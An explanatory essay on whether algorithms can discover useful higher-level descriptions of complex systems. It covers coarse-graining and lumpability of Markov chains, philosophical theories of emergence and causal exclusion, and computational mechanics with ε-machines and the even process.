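# Can algorithms discover the relevant higher-level descriptions of complex systems?

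## What is a higher-level description, and what would it take to discover one?

A higher-level description of a system uses a few summary quantities instead of describing all its parts. Physicists describe the air in a room by its temperature and pressure and leave out the positions and velocities of roughly 10^27 molecules. Biologists treat a species as a single unit, although the animals in it differ widely, and economists do the same with a firm, although it is made up of people. Scientists have mostly found such descriptions by insight and intuition, as Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014) observe in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, and have had no general way to tell whether a better choice was available. In recent decades, researchers in physics, computer science and neuroscience have tried to automate the choice with programs that take a detailed model or a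 record of measurements and search for the summary quantities.

A microstate is a complete specification of a system at the most detailed level under consideration. For a classical gas, this means the position and velocity of every molecule. A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map that groups microstates to give a less detailed description, and a macrovariable is a variable whose value depends only on which group the system is in. Temperature is a macrovariable because it comes from averaging the kinetic energy of the molecules, so a vast number of different arrangements share the same temperature. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) adds that this average is sharp only when there are many molecules. Its relative fluctuation shrinks as 1/√N, from about one part in ten for a hundred molecules to one part in a hundred billion for 10^22. The groups can also differ enormously in size.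 For 100 coins, exactly one microstate has all heads, while about 10^29 have fifty heads and fifty tails (Chakraborty, 2026, *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*).

John Conway's Game of Life, devised in 1970, gives an example from outside physics. It is played on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours (out of eight) stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The microstate is the whole pattern of live and dead cells. Certain patterns of five live cells, called gliders, reappear after four steps in the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal. Given a glider's row and column, its heading, and which of its four phases it is in, one can predict its later position without applying the rule cell by cell. After four thousand steps, for example, it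 will be a thousand cells further along the diagonal.

That forecast is reliable only until the glider collides with other live cells, which usually breaks it up. An empty margin around the glider keeps it safe for a certain number of steps, because influence in the Game of Life spreads at most one cell per step. Many boards contain the same glider but differ elsewhere, so forecasting further ahead requires looking at the rest of the board.

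Temperature and gliders are useful because one can forecast with them without going back to the parts. A higher-level description with this property is called closed, meaning that its present state predicts its future as well as the microstate does. Fernando Rosas, a complex-systems scientist at the University of Sussex, says in Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges*, "All the details below the macro are not helpful for predicting the macro." *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) represents closure as a square with two routes between opposite corners. One route runs the system for a step and then coarse-grains the result. The other coarse-grains first and then applies a rule stated purely in macrovariables. The level is closed if there is such a rule for which both routes always give the same result.

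### Testing a grouping

Most systems of interest have some randomness in them, or we know too little about them to predict them exactly, so we have to define closure in terms of probabilities. In a Markov process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. In snakes and ladders, for example, the next square depends only on the present square and the roll of the die. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The upper and lower faces of a tossed fair coin share 1 bit of mutual information, while two coins tossed separately share none.

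Atay and colleagues call the higher level informationally closed when I(Y′; X | Y) = 0, where X is the present microstate, Y is the present value of the macrovariable, and Y′ is its value one step later. This means that once Y is known, X adds no information about Y′.

The Ehrenfest model, a simplified gas, satisfies this equation exactly. It has N molecules in two connected chambers, and at each step one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber. The microstate lists the chamber of every molecule, so there are 2^N microstates. Let the macrovariable be the number m of molecules on the left. It falls by one with probability m/N and rises by one with probability (N − m)/N, regardless of which molecules are on the left. Chakraborty calculates that in equilibrium the microstate has an entropy of N bits and the count has about ½ log₂(πeN/2), which for 100 molecules is 4.4 bits out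 of 100. The other 95.6 bits don't help predict the count. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) conclude that one can therefore simulate the count exactly without simulating the molecules.

The count works because the rule is the same for every molecule. Most groupings have no such symmetry. Merging states typically destroys the Markov property, according to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024), so closed groupings are the exception.

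The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the general test in the early 1960s. It applies to a Markov process whose states have been divided into groups. The grouping is lumpable, meaning that the groups form a Markov process of their own from any starting distribution, if and only if all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group.

Here is a process with three states. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

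| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

We can merge states 1 and 2 because each moves to state 3 with the same probability, 0.2, and so stays within the pair with probability 0.8. State 3 is alone in its group, so it needs no such check. It moves into the pair with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The two groups therefore form a Markov process with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and anyone interested only in that process no longer needs the original table.

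The other pairings fail. States 1 and 3 cannot be merged because the probability of moving to state 2 is 0.3 from state 1 but 0.1 from state 3. States 2 and 3 cannot be merged because the probability of moving to state 1 is 0.2 from state 2 but 0.3 from state 3.

The two other ways to group three states pass automatically. One leaves every state in its own group, which changes nothing. The other puts all three states in a single group, so the system is certain to be in that group at the next step. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore point out that a scientist who lumps all the microstates of any physical system into a single "macrostate" will always predict correctly but will have captured nothing. The definition in *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) therefore counts a process as lumpable only if some non-trivial grouping passes.

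In the long run the three states are equally common, because the columns of the table add up to 1, as the rows do. We can use this to calculate figures for all five groupings.

| Grouping | Closed? | Bits the microstate adds about the next group | Bits the present group carries about the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | yes | 0 | 0.201 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | yes | 0 | 0.113 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | no | 0.031 | 0.113 |
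| {2, 3}, {1} | no | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| {1, 2, 3} | yes | 0 | 0 |

The pairing of 1 and 3 is the worse of the two failures, and the harder to notice. Suppose someone watches the process after it has settled down and records only whether it is in state 2 or in the pair. The record will have exactly the statistics of the closed pairing, with a probability of 0.2 for leaving the pair and 0.4 for entering it. It will show no dependence on earlier steps, because states 1 and 3 are equally likely within the pair whatever the record so far. A program given only this record could not tell the two pairings apart, yet knowing the microstate would change the probability of leaving from 0.2 to either 0.3 or 0.1. Atay and colleagues note that closure implies that the higher level is a Markov process, but the converse does not hold.

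Closure alone does not determine which description to choose, even after the two trivial cases are ruled out. In the two-chamber gas, whether molecule number 7 is on the left is a closed macrovariable, because it changes with probability 1/N wherever the other molecules are. Whether the count m is even or odd is also closed. It changes at every step, so it can be predicted perfectly, but the prediction has no obvious use.

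The number of possible groupings also grows very fast. Three states allow five groupings, few enough to check by hand. Four states allow 15, five allow 52 and eight allow 4,140, according to *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025); ten states allow 115,975. (These are the Bell numbers, which count the ways of dividing a set into non-empty groups.) The number of states, in turn, grows faster than the number of parts. Three on-off switches have eight states, and a strip of ten cells from the Game of Life has 1,024. Jansma and Hoel say a grouping picked at random is usually "junk", like an average over random pieces of different transistors in a computer. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) says that checking the groupings one by one is impractical even for processes of moderate size. This leaves open how much computation cleverer methods can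 save.

### Existence, search and relevance

An algorithm can discover the relevant higher-level description of a system only if a good higher-level description exists, a search can find it, and it is the relevant one. Some of these conditions can hold without the others, and much confusion comes from assuming that if one holds, the others do too.

Whether a nontrivial closed grouping exists depends on the dynamics. The three-state process has one, but changing its second row to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) leaves it with none, because every pairing then fails. Whether a proposed grouping passes the test depends only on the numbers in the table, though somebody has to propose it. In that sense, Chris Adami, a complex-systems researcher at Michigan State University, was right to tell Quanta Magazine that the macroscale is "just degrees of freedom that you've invented". (Whether passing the test amounts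 to emergence is a further dispute.) Real systems rarely pass exactly, so Atay and colleagues also treat closure as a matter of degree, measured by how far apart the two routes around their square end up. Someone must then judge how much error is tolerable.

A search can miss a good description even when one exists. There may be 115,975 possible groupings and only enough time to check a few thousand. The program may also have too little data. The worked example started from known probabilities, but a program with a finite record has to estimate them. It might estimate the two equal probabilities of 0.2 as 0.19 and 0.22, and it would then need a rule for deciding whether the difference is noise.

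A closed description may not be relevant to the person using it. Suppose the three states are conditions of a pump, and the pump leaks in state 2. The maintenance crew want to know whether it is leaking, so they need a grouping that separates state 2 from states 1 and 3. That grouping is not closed, and the closed one puts state 2 together with a state in which the pump is sound. A search for closed groupings would therefore return a correct answer that is no use to the crew. The smallest closed description that still distinguishes a leak is the full list of three states, so the crew should not simplify at all. Gases raise a milder form of the same issue. Shalizi and Moore point out that physicists can describe many systems either by system-wide thermodynamic quantities or, in finer detail, by the local densities of hydrodynamics, and that both kinds of theory are well confirmed. Which level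 is relevant depends on what someone wants to know about the system.

### What a search needs from outside

Every search needs observables, a class of candidate descriptions and a criterion of success, and it can produce these itself only by relying on an earlier choice of the same kind.

Observables are the quantities that someone measures and gives to the algorithm. Shalizi and Moore treat them as the subjective ingredient in any macrostate, because they depend on what the observer can measure, and treat the dynamics as the objective ingredient. A poor choice of observables can hide an important distinction without leaving any sign of it in the data. If the pump has a single sensor, which detects leaks, the record distinguishes state 2 from the other two states but doesn't distinguish state 1 from state 3. Once the pump has settled down, nothing in the record shows that this distinction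 is missing.

A search can find only descriptions that are among its candidates. In the worked example, the candidates were all the ways of dividing the states into groups. For larger systems, a researcher has to restrict the candidates, for instance to averages over regions or sums of a few measured quantities. Suppose a program studying the Game of Life may consider only the number of live cells in each fixed block of the board. A glider moves from block to block, and its heading and phase are not among the candidates, so the program will not find them however long it runs.

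The criterion must add something to closure that rules out the trivial answers, and small changes in that addition can change which grouping is best. Suppose we score each closed grouping in the table by the information its present group carries about the next. The original three states score highest, with 0.201 bits, and no other grouping can beat them because merging states never increases this quantity. If we subtract a penalty of 0.1 bits for every group beyond the first, the pairing of 1 and 2 scores highest with 0.013, against 0.001 for the original states and 0 for the single group. But if we use a seemingly similar penalty, proportional to the entropy of the description, the pairing is never best, however large or small the penalty. The original three states are best when the penalty is below about 0.127 for each bit of entropy, and the single group is best above that.

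When the purpose is prediction, Wolpert and colleagues take four things as given by the problem or the scientist who poses it: the process by which the microstates evolve, the quantity to forecast, a measure of accuracy, and a weighting of the near future against the far. The optimisation then searches for a set of macrostates with their own dynamics, a map from microstates to macrostates, and a map from macrostates to forecasts, balancing accuracy against the amount of computation. In one of their examples, an observer of a flock of birds may want to predict the position of the flock's centre of mass but not of each bird. An observer following one tagged bird would have to specify a different quantity, and could get different macrostates from the same flight paths.

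## What do theories of emergence imply for an automated search?

A search can succeed only if the program's input contains the higher-level facts or enough information to derive them. In the debate over emergence, philosophers have long disagreed about whether facts about a system's parts are ever enough. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, describes emergent phenomena as dependent on underlying processes yet in some way autonomous from them. Philosophers also disagree about what this autonomy is, and their answers have different consequences for what a program could find.

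### When facts about the parts are not enough

C. D. Broad gave a classic account of emergence in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). In his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in other wholes. Broad added that the parts and their arrangement still completely determine the property, so it appears whenever the same parts are arranged in the same way.

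One of his examples was silver chloride. In 1925 chemists could not deduce its properties from those of silver and chlorine, and had to study samples of the compound. Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule, and chemistry soon stopped looking like a good case of emergence in Broad's sense. If it had been one, a program would have failed to find the properties of silver chloride from even complete data on silver and on chlorine, but would have had no special difficulty once it had data on the compound. A law that connects a whole with its parts shows up in data like any other regularity.

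The physicist Philip Anderson made a weaker claim in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. His main evidence was broken symmetry, which Rizi illustrates with a fridge magnet. Above about 450°C, the spins of its electrons have no common direction. Below that temperature they line up, and a single quantity, the magnetisation, summarises some 10^23 of them. The equation for the spins is the same at both temperatures and treats opposite directions alike, so nobody can work out the magnet's direction from it. A program with snapshots of many cold magnets could find the magnetisation quite easily, because the magnetisation accounts for much of the difference between snapshots. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, connect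 "more is different" with replacing high-dimensional mechanisms with lower-dimensional effective variables, which is close to what a search for macrovariables tries to do.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguishes strong from weak emergence, which people often confuse. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent if it is only unexpected, given the principles of the lower level. Gliders in Conway's Game of Life are weakly emergent on this definition, because they follow from the rule and the starting board but few people would foresee them. Unexpectedness depends on the observer, so a program could not test for it without a model of what the observer expects. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, try to classify emergence without appealing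 to surprise or novelty.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues for a strongly emergent variety of free will. Bedau sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science, and complains that nearly all attempts to provide such evidence go back to a single theory of consciousness from the 1960s.

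Chalmers holds that a person's brain state determines their experience through a law of nature that does not follow from physics. If he is right, there is a map from brain states to experiences, presumably many-to-one, and a broad enough search would include it among its candidate coarse-grainings. But purely physical data would not distinguish it from the other candidates. A program that also received a record of the experiences could find the map with ordinary statistics. That record would have to come from people's reports, and someone would have to decide that the reports are measurements of experience.

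Chalmers also describes an intermediate case, in which the basic laws are incomplete and further laws apply when the parts form certain high-level configurations. Predictions based only on the basic laws and the initial conditions would then be wrong, but one could still deduce the high-level facts from all the low-level facts throughout space and time. Chalmers knows of no compelling example, but thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find one.

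Suppose the cells in the Game of Life follow Conway's rule, except that every isolated two-by-two block of live cells, which would normally last forever, vanishes if there is a glider anywhere on the board. A program that starts with Conway's rule and the first board will predict that the blocks last. A program with a record of successive boards has evidence against this, because identical blocks with identical surroundings sometimes last and sometimes vanish. If it searches only rules about a cell and its near neighbours, it can at best give each block a probability of vanishing. It can find the law only if its candidate variables include whether there is a glider on the board.

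### Searching the results of a simulation

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weak emergence by how hard a phenomenon is to derive, not how surprising it is. A macrostate is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the micro-level rule and the external conditions, but only by simulating the changes in the parts step by step. The paper contrasts the Game of Life with a simpler rule, Spreading Life, under which any cell with a live neighbour comes alive and no cell ever dies. Under this rule, one can tell without a simulation that a single live cell will grow into an ever larger square, so that growth is not weakly emergent.

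In Conway's Game of Life, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino throws out debris and gliders for hundreds of steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, apart from the gliders that have escaped. Even an infinitely fast computer would have to go through the steps to find this out. Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility.

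*Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses an objection by Wilson and others that this definition concerns our knowledge and not the world. Bedau holds that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. This makes it objective but hard to apply, because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

If there is no shortcut, a program has to look for patterns in the results of a run because it cannot derive them from the rule. To find out how often random boards quickly produce a glider, Bedau proposes running many of them and counting. The result is a small statistical law, and he thinks observation is generally the only way to discover laws of this kind. For example, if Conway's rule is changed so that live cells survive only with exactly three live neighbours, instead of two or three, random boards soon shrink to a few still or blinking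 patterns. If birth and survival both require exactly two live neighbours, almost any starting pattern grows into a chaotic mass that spreads across the board. Bedau says that a little experimentation establishes both facts, but neither is obvious from the rules.

However, no finite simulation could show that the remains of the R pentomino will never grow again. That requires an argument from the rule. For instance, an undisturbed two-by-two block never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours and so survives, and each dead cell beside the block has at most two and so stays dead. A program that could combine simulation with proof would therefore find more than a program that only analysed runs.

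The program also has to decide what to measure in a run. Bedau's other example is a model by Norman Packard in which simulated creatures look for food and pass on their genes with mutations. Bedau and his colleagues let the mutation rate itself evolve, because they suspected it would settle where a population could both keep useful genes and try out new ones. They plotted the average mutation rate, the uneaten food and the size of the population, among other things, and the rate fell to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. When they scrambled every creature's behavioural genes at step 333,333, the rate rose sharply and later came back down. The experimenters chose these quantities because they had a hypothesis, whereas a program would have to pick them out from the enormous number it could calculate from the raw state of the model.

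Some of the patterns in a run are accidents. A glider gun is a configuration that fires gliders at regular intervals, every 46 steps in one of Bedau's examples. An irregular heap of live cells might also happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders, and a record of the gliders alone would look the same in both cases. Bedau says that only the gun supports claims about what would have happened otherwise. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have gone on to fire more, and any other gun that fired the same kind of glider would have done the same. He concludes that the gun is an objective structure, while the stream from the heap is a mere effect of its details. (Whether regularities like this are real or just convenient is the question behind Daniel Dennett's term "real pattern".)

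A program can tell the gun from the heap by running the simulation longer, because the gun returns to the same state every 46 steps and the heap does not. Without this difference, one could object that the distinction is circular, since Bedau allows any change to the cells as long as the result is still a gun, and the heap would also have emitted its gliders as long as it was still the same heap.

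### Does the higher level cause anything?

Bedau follows a single cell in the path of such a gun. Each time a glider passes, the cell is alive for four steps and then dead for 42. It seems natural to say that the gun causes this rhythm. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, in a series of works from the early 1990s on, developed an argument against causes of this sort, known as the exclusion argument. His main target was the view that mental properties are distinct from physical ones and yet act on the body, but the argument applies equally to the gun:

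1. Being a glider gun is a different property from being the particular arrangement of cells that makes up this gun, since other arrangements are guns too.
2. The arrangement settles whether there is a gun, so there cannot be a difference in the second without a difference in the first.
3. The arrangement of the cells on the board, together with the rule, is sufficient for what the cell in the gun's path does later.
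4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at once.
5. Guns and their cells are not like the two bullets.
6. So being a glider gun does not cause what the cell does.

The conclusion also applies to higher-level effects, because a gun could cause the next glider only by causing certain cells to be alive, which step 6 rules out.

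Bedau replies that the gun's influence is just the influence of its cells, added up over space and time. The cells' influence constitutes the gun's, so the two are not distinct in the way the argument requires and do not compete. A gun can also affect cells without circularity, because it affects what they do later, not the cells that make it up now.

Stephen Yablo argued against step 4 in *Mental Causation* (1992). He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, and so was its being red, yet nobody thinks the two compete, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo also proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference. The pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so redness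 is a better candidate for the cause than scarletness.

A program could easily apply proportionality by recording the pigeon's response to each shade and merging the shades that have the same effect. The result depends on which effect the experimenter records. If the pigeon pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson, a program that predicts the force of the peck has to keep the two shades separate. Proportionality also permits some strange variables. If the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles her chin, "red or tickled" fits the effect better than "red", but few biologists would want to use that variable. The program would therefore need some further limit on which variables it considers.

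James Woodward replies using the interventionist account of causation from his *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention may affect Y only through X. Kim's argument suggests testing whether anything changes when the gun is removed but the cells are kept fixed. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2015), Woodward objects that this test is impossible, so it cannot count against higher-level causes. The proper experiment is to remove the gun and let its cells change as they must. The rhythm then stops, so the gun was a cause of it.

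For this to work, different ways of setting the higher-level variable to the same value must have the same effect. This fails in the three-state process from the worked example if we group states 1 and 3. The system's chance of leaving the pair depends on which of the two states we put it in, so "being in the pair" has no definite effect. Total cholesterol has the same problem, because its effect on heart disease depends on which kind of cholesterol has risen. Interventions can also reveal differences that are missing from observations. We could not distinguish this pairing from the closed one using the record of the settled process, but an experimenter could by starting the system sometimes in state 1 and sometimes in state 3. Erik Hoel has since proposed a numerical measure of causal strength based on interventions. He uses the term "causal emergence" for cases where a higher level has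 stronger causal relations than the level below by this measure.

### Phase transitions and infinite limits

Physicists usually define a phase transition as a point where a system's free energy, F, stops being a smooth function of quantities such as temperature. For a magnet with finitely many microstates, F = −kT ln Σ exp(−Eᵢ/kT), where Eᵢ is the energy of microstate i, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Every term in the sum is positive and smooth at any temperature above zero, so F is smooth too. By this definition, a magnet can have a phase transition only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

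In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Robert Batterman argues that such limits are indispensable to some explanations. He asks why systems made of quite different things behave alike. Rizi gives the example of fluids and magnets, which follow the same laws near their critical points. Physicists explain this by coarse-graining a system repeatedly and tracking how its equation changes. Many different equations approach the same fixed point, and the details in which they differ fade away. This explanation assumes an infinite system. For Batterman, deriving the behaviour of each finite fluid and magnet separately would not explain why they behave alike.

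Jeremy Butterfield replied in *Less is Different* (2011) that emergence and deduction are compatible. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with the behaviour of some other system, such as a smaller one. One can deduce such behaviour by taking the limit of infinite system size, and large finite systems already show it to a good approximation.

A magnet below its critical temperature illustrates the second point. If we slowly reverse an outside magnetic field, the equilibrium magnetisation of an infinite magnet jumps from one direction to the other as the field passes through zero. With N atoms, the change is spread over a field range of roughly kT/(Nμ), where μ is the magnetic moment of an atom. At room temperature, this range is about 4 tesla for a hundred atoms and 4 × 10⁻²⁰ tesla for 10²² atoms, which is too narrow for any instrument to resolve. *Towards a Theory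 of Emergence for the Physical Sciences* (2019) distinguishes essential idealisations from those that an ordinary approximation could replace, and treats phonons, the vibrations in a crystal that physicists describe as particles, as replaceable.

### Is there a single ladder of levels?

Wolpert and Krakauer (2026) show in *The Logic of Emergence* that the same set of scientific fields can have several partial orders, so "higher-level" need not refer to a place on a single ladder with physics at the bottom. A partial order ranks some pairs of things and may leave others unranked. The whole numbers, for example, can be ordered by size or by divisibility. By size, 4 comes before 6, but divisibility leaves them unranked because neither divides the other. Wolpert and Krakauer use model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal theories relate to the structures that make them true, and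 their examples include the emergence of genetics from chemistry and of psychology from neurobiology. They also consider a different relation between fields, one that allows cycles, and show that under it all of science may have to collapse into a single field.

If so, asking a program for "the next level up" is ambiguous unless the user specifies which relation between levels they mean. A description that is one step up by one relation may be several steps up by another, or not comparable.

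beim Graben (2024), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, identifies something else that the lower level may not supply. On the view he defends, the lower level provides necessary conditions for a higher-level description but not sufficient ones. To get from molecules to temperature, a physicist restricts attention to thermal equilibrium, a condition that comes from thermodynamics and not from the mechanics of the molecules. The observer chooses this context, but not every choice works, because the states it picks out have to be stable. A program could test many proposed contexts for stability, though several might pass.

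### Which disputes affect discovery?

Kim and his critics agree about what every cell on the board will do. If Kim is right, a program that finds glider guns has found a summary and not an additional cause, but its forecasts are equally accurate either way. A search for predictive macrovariables can therefore ignore the exclusion argument. A search for causal macrovariables needs a definition of causation, and the definitions in the replies to Kim can select different variables. For example, being scarlet passes Woodward's basic test, because changing the triangle from scarlet to blue would stop the pigeon pecking, but it is too specific to be Yablo's proportional cause.

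The argument over infinite limits makes little difference to an automated search, because all data come from finite systems. No measurement will distinguish a true jump from the very steep curve of a large magnet. A program may be able to describe the curve more briefly if its candidates include functions with jumps, and a researcher can include them without taking a side. Having data from more than one kind of system does matter, because a program with data on only one magnet cannot find that fluids behave in the same way, whoever is right about the explanation.

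Strong emergence would change what a program needs as input, but a failed search could never establish it. The search might have failed because nobody has found the derivation yet, as with the chemical bond in 1925, or because the derivation takes more computation than anyone can carry out. In all three cases, a researcher can measure the higher-level quantity directly and give it to the program. People measured temperature with thermometers, for example, long before they had a molecular theory of heat.

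A pattern also isn't necessarily worth finding just because it is emergent. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that some formal conditions for emergence hold even when all microstates are lumped into a single state, and that another condition holds for a cascading failure.

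## Can an algorithm find the states that best predict a system's future?

The lumpability test can only check a grouping that somebody has already proposed. Computational mechanics, which the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, constructs the groups from a record of observations. It treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same forecast. Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi later proved that, for given observations, no other states predict as well while keeping less information about the past.

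### Grouping histories by their forecasts

Suppose we have an endless sequence of symbols from a process whose statistics don't change over time, and we cut it at some point into a past and a future. Two pasts, s and s′, are equivalent if every possible future is as probable after one as after the other:

P(future | s) = P(future | s′)

A causal state is a set of pasts that all give the same probabilities for the future. Tosses of a fair coin have just one causal state, because past tosses don't change the odds of future ones. The alternating sequence 010101… has two, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1.

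The word "causal" can mislead, because the definition of a causal state uses only the probabilities of what an observer sees, and applying it doesn't require intervening on the system. Shalizi and Moore justify the word partly on the ground that a causal state screens off the past, so once we know the state, the rest of the history doesn't improve the forecast. Statisticians look for the same property when they try to infer causes from data.

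Shalizi and Moore call a grouping of pasts prescient if it carries as much information about the future as the whole past does. The causal states are prescient because all the pasts in one state share a forecast, so someone who knows only the state can still make that forecast. If a grouping puts together two pasts with different forecasts, someone who knows only the group has to use a weighted average of the two, which is wrong for both, so the grouping loses information. Each group in a prescient grouping must therefore be a causal state or part of one, which makes the causal states the coarsest prescient grouping (ignoring sets of pasts with a total probability of zero).

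Splitting the groups in a grouping never lowers its entropy, so the causal states also have the lowest entropy of any prescient grouping. This entropy, written C_μ, is called the statistical complexity of the process, and it measures how much information about the past an optimal forecaster has to keep.

The causal states form a Markov process even if the symbols do not. These states and their transition probabilities make up the ε-machine. This model is unifilar, meaning that the present state and the next symbol together determine the next state. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) describes the ε-machine as the only minimal unifilar model of a process, and *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes it as an exact solution to the problem of optimal minimal prediction.

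The solution maximises accuracy first and brevity second, without trading one for the other. Two pasts whose forecasts differ only in the sixth decimal place belong to different causal states, however much merging them would simplify the model. Someone who would accept slightly worse forecasts for a much smaller model has to specify how much accuracy a given reduction in size is worth, as in the optimisation that Wolpert and colleagues propose.

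### The even process

The standard example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. It can contain 0110 and 011110 but never 010 or 01110. A machine with two states, A and B, generates it. In state A, the machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it prints 0 and stays in A, and on tails it prints 1 and moves to B. In state B, it always prints 1 and goes back to A.

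The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, so the machine has two causal states. If the number is even, the machine is in state A and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the machine is in state B and the next symbol is certain to be 1.

A program that uses only a fixed window of past symbols cannot predict as well as one that keeps track of the two states. Suppose the window covers ten symbols and they are all 1s. Those symbols don't determine whether the run began an even or an odd number of steps ago. The machine is then in A with probability 2/3, so the program's best forecast gives a 0 a probability of 1/3, when the right figure is 1/2 if the machine is in A and zero if it isn't. This happens at one step in 32. With a window of twenty symbols it happens at one step in 1,024, and no finite window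 eliminates the problem. The table of forecasts also grows with the window. A ten-symbol window needs up to 232 entries, one for each possible sequence.

The machine visits B after half of its visits to A, so in the long run it spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B. The statistical complexity is therefore

C_μ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits.

The entropy rate, h, is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains for a forecaster who knows the causal state. It is 1 bit in A and zero in B, so the average is 0.667 bits per symbol. A forecaster who ignored the past and knew only that two-thirds of the symbols are 1s would have 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol, which equals the statistical complexity only by coincidence. A fair coin has a higher entropy rate than the even process, at 1 bit per toss, but its statistical complexity is zero because past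 tosses don't help predict future ones.

### Estimating causal states from data

In practice, nobody has the exact probabilities or an infinite past. Shalizi and Kristina Klinkner's algorithm CSSR, short for causal-state splitting reconstruction, starts by assuming only one state and adds others when the data require it. It lengthens the histories one symbol at a time, up to a maximum that the user sets. For each longer history, it tests whether the next symbol's distribution differs significantly from the distribution for the other histories in the same state. If it does, the algorithm moves the history to an existing state that matches, or to a new one if none matches. It then splits states until the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state, and it discards any state that the process leaves and never returns to.

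For the even process, the true probabilities behind the first few tests are these:

| Most recent symbols | Probability that the next is 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 01 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.667 |
| 011 | 0.5 |
| 111 | 0.75 |

The histories 0 and 011 give the same forecast, so with enough data they end up in the same state, A. The history 01 goes into another state, B. Histories made up entirely of 1s match neither, but the process leaves their states for good at the first 0, so the last step removes those states. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) interprets transient states like these as the effort an observer needs to synchronise with the process, which here means waiting for a 0.

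The tests also require a choice of significance level. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5 per cent level will still find one about one time in twenty, which can create spurious states. A stricter level will miss more of the real differences in a short record. Shalizi and Moore say that reconstruction algorithms converge on the correct causal states with enough data, under mild statistical assumptions, but this does not guarantee the correct states from a finite record.

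Measurements such as temperature or voltage are continuous, so exactly the same history may never occur twice. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) handles this with kernels, functions that score how similar two histories or two futures are, and tests the method on two simulated and two real data sets. According to the paper, the estimates may not converge when the conditions of its theorems fail or can't be checked, but this is a minor concern in practice because real applications have only finite data anyway.

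### How the choice of observables matters

The causal states depend on which symbols are in the record. Shalizi and Moore base their account of macrostates in physics on this dependence. An observer begins with quantities that she can measure and cares about. If their present values predict their future less well than their history does, she looks for further quantities until the description is Markov. Once she has chosen the initial quantities, the system's dynamics determine the final description, which is the set of causal states.

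Sometimes the first choice of variables is already good enough. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, nothing predicts future pressure, volume and temperature better than their current values do.

In other cases the description is incomplete. The magnetisation of a piece of iron, for example, depends on past applied fields as well as the present one. A physicist can complete the description by adding either a record of past fields or the present magnetisation. Usually many variables could complete a description in this way, and Shalizi and Moore prove that they all add the same amount of information to the original observables. However, none of these variables is guaranteed to be measurable. If none can be measured, the description has to include the system's history instead.

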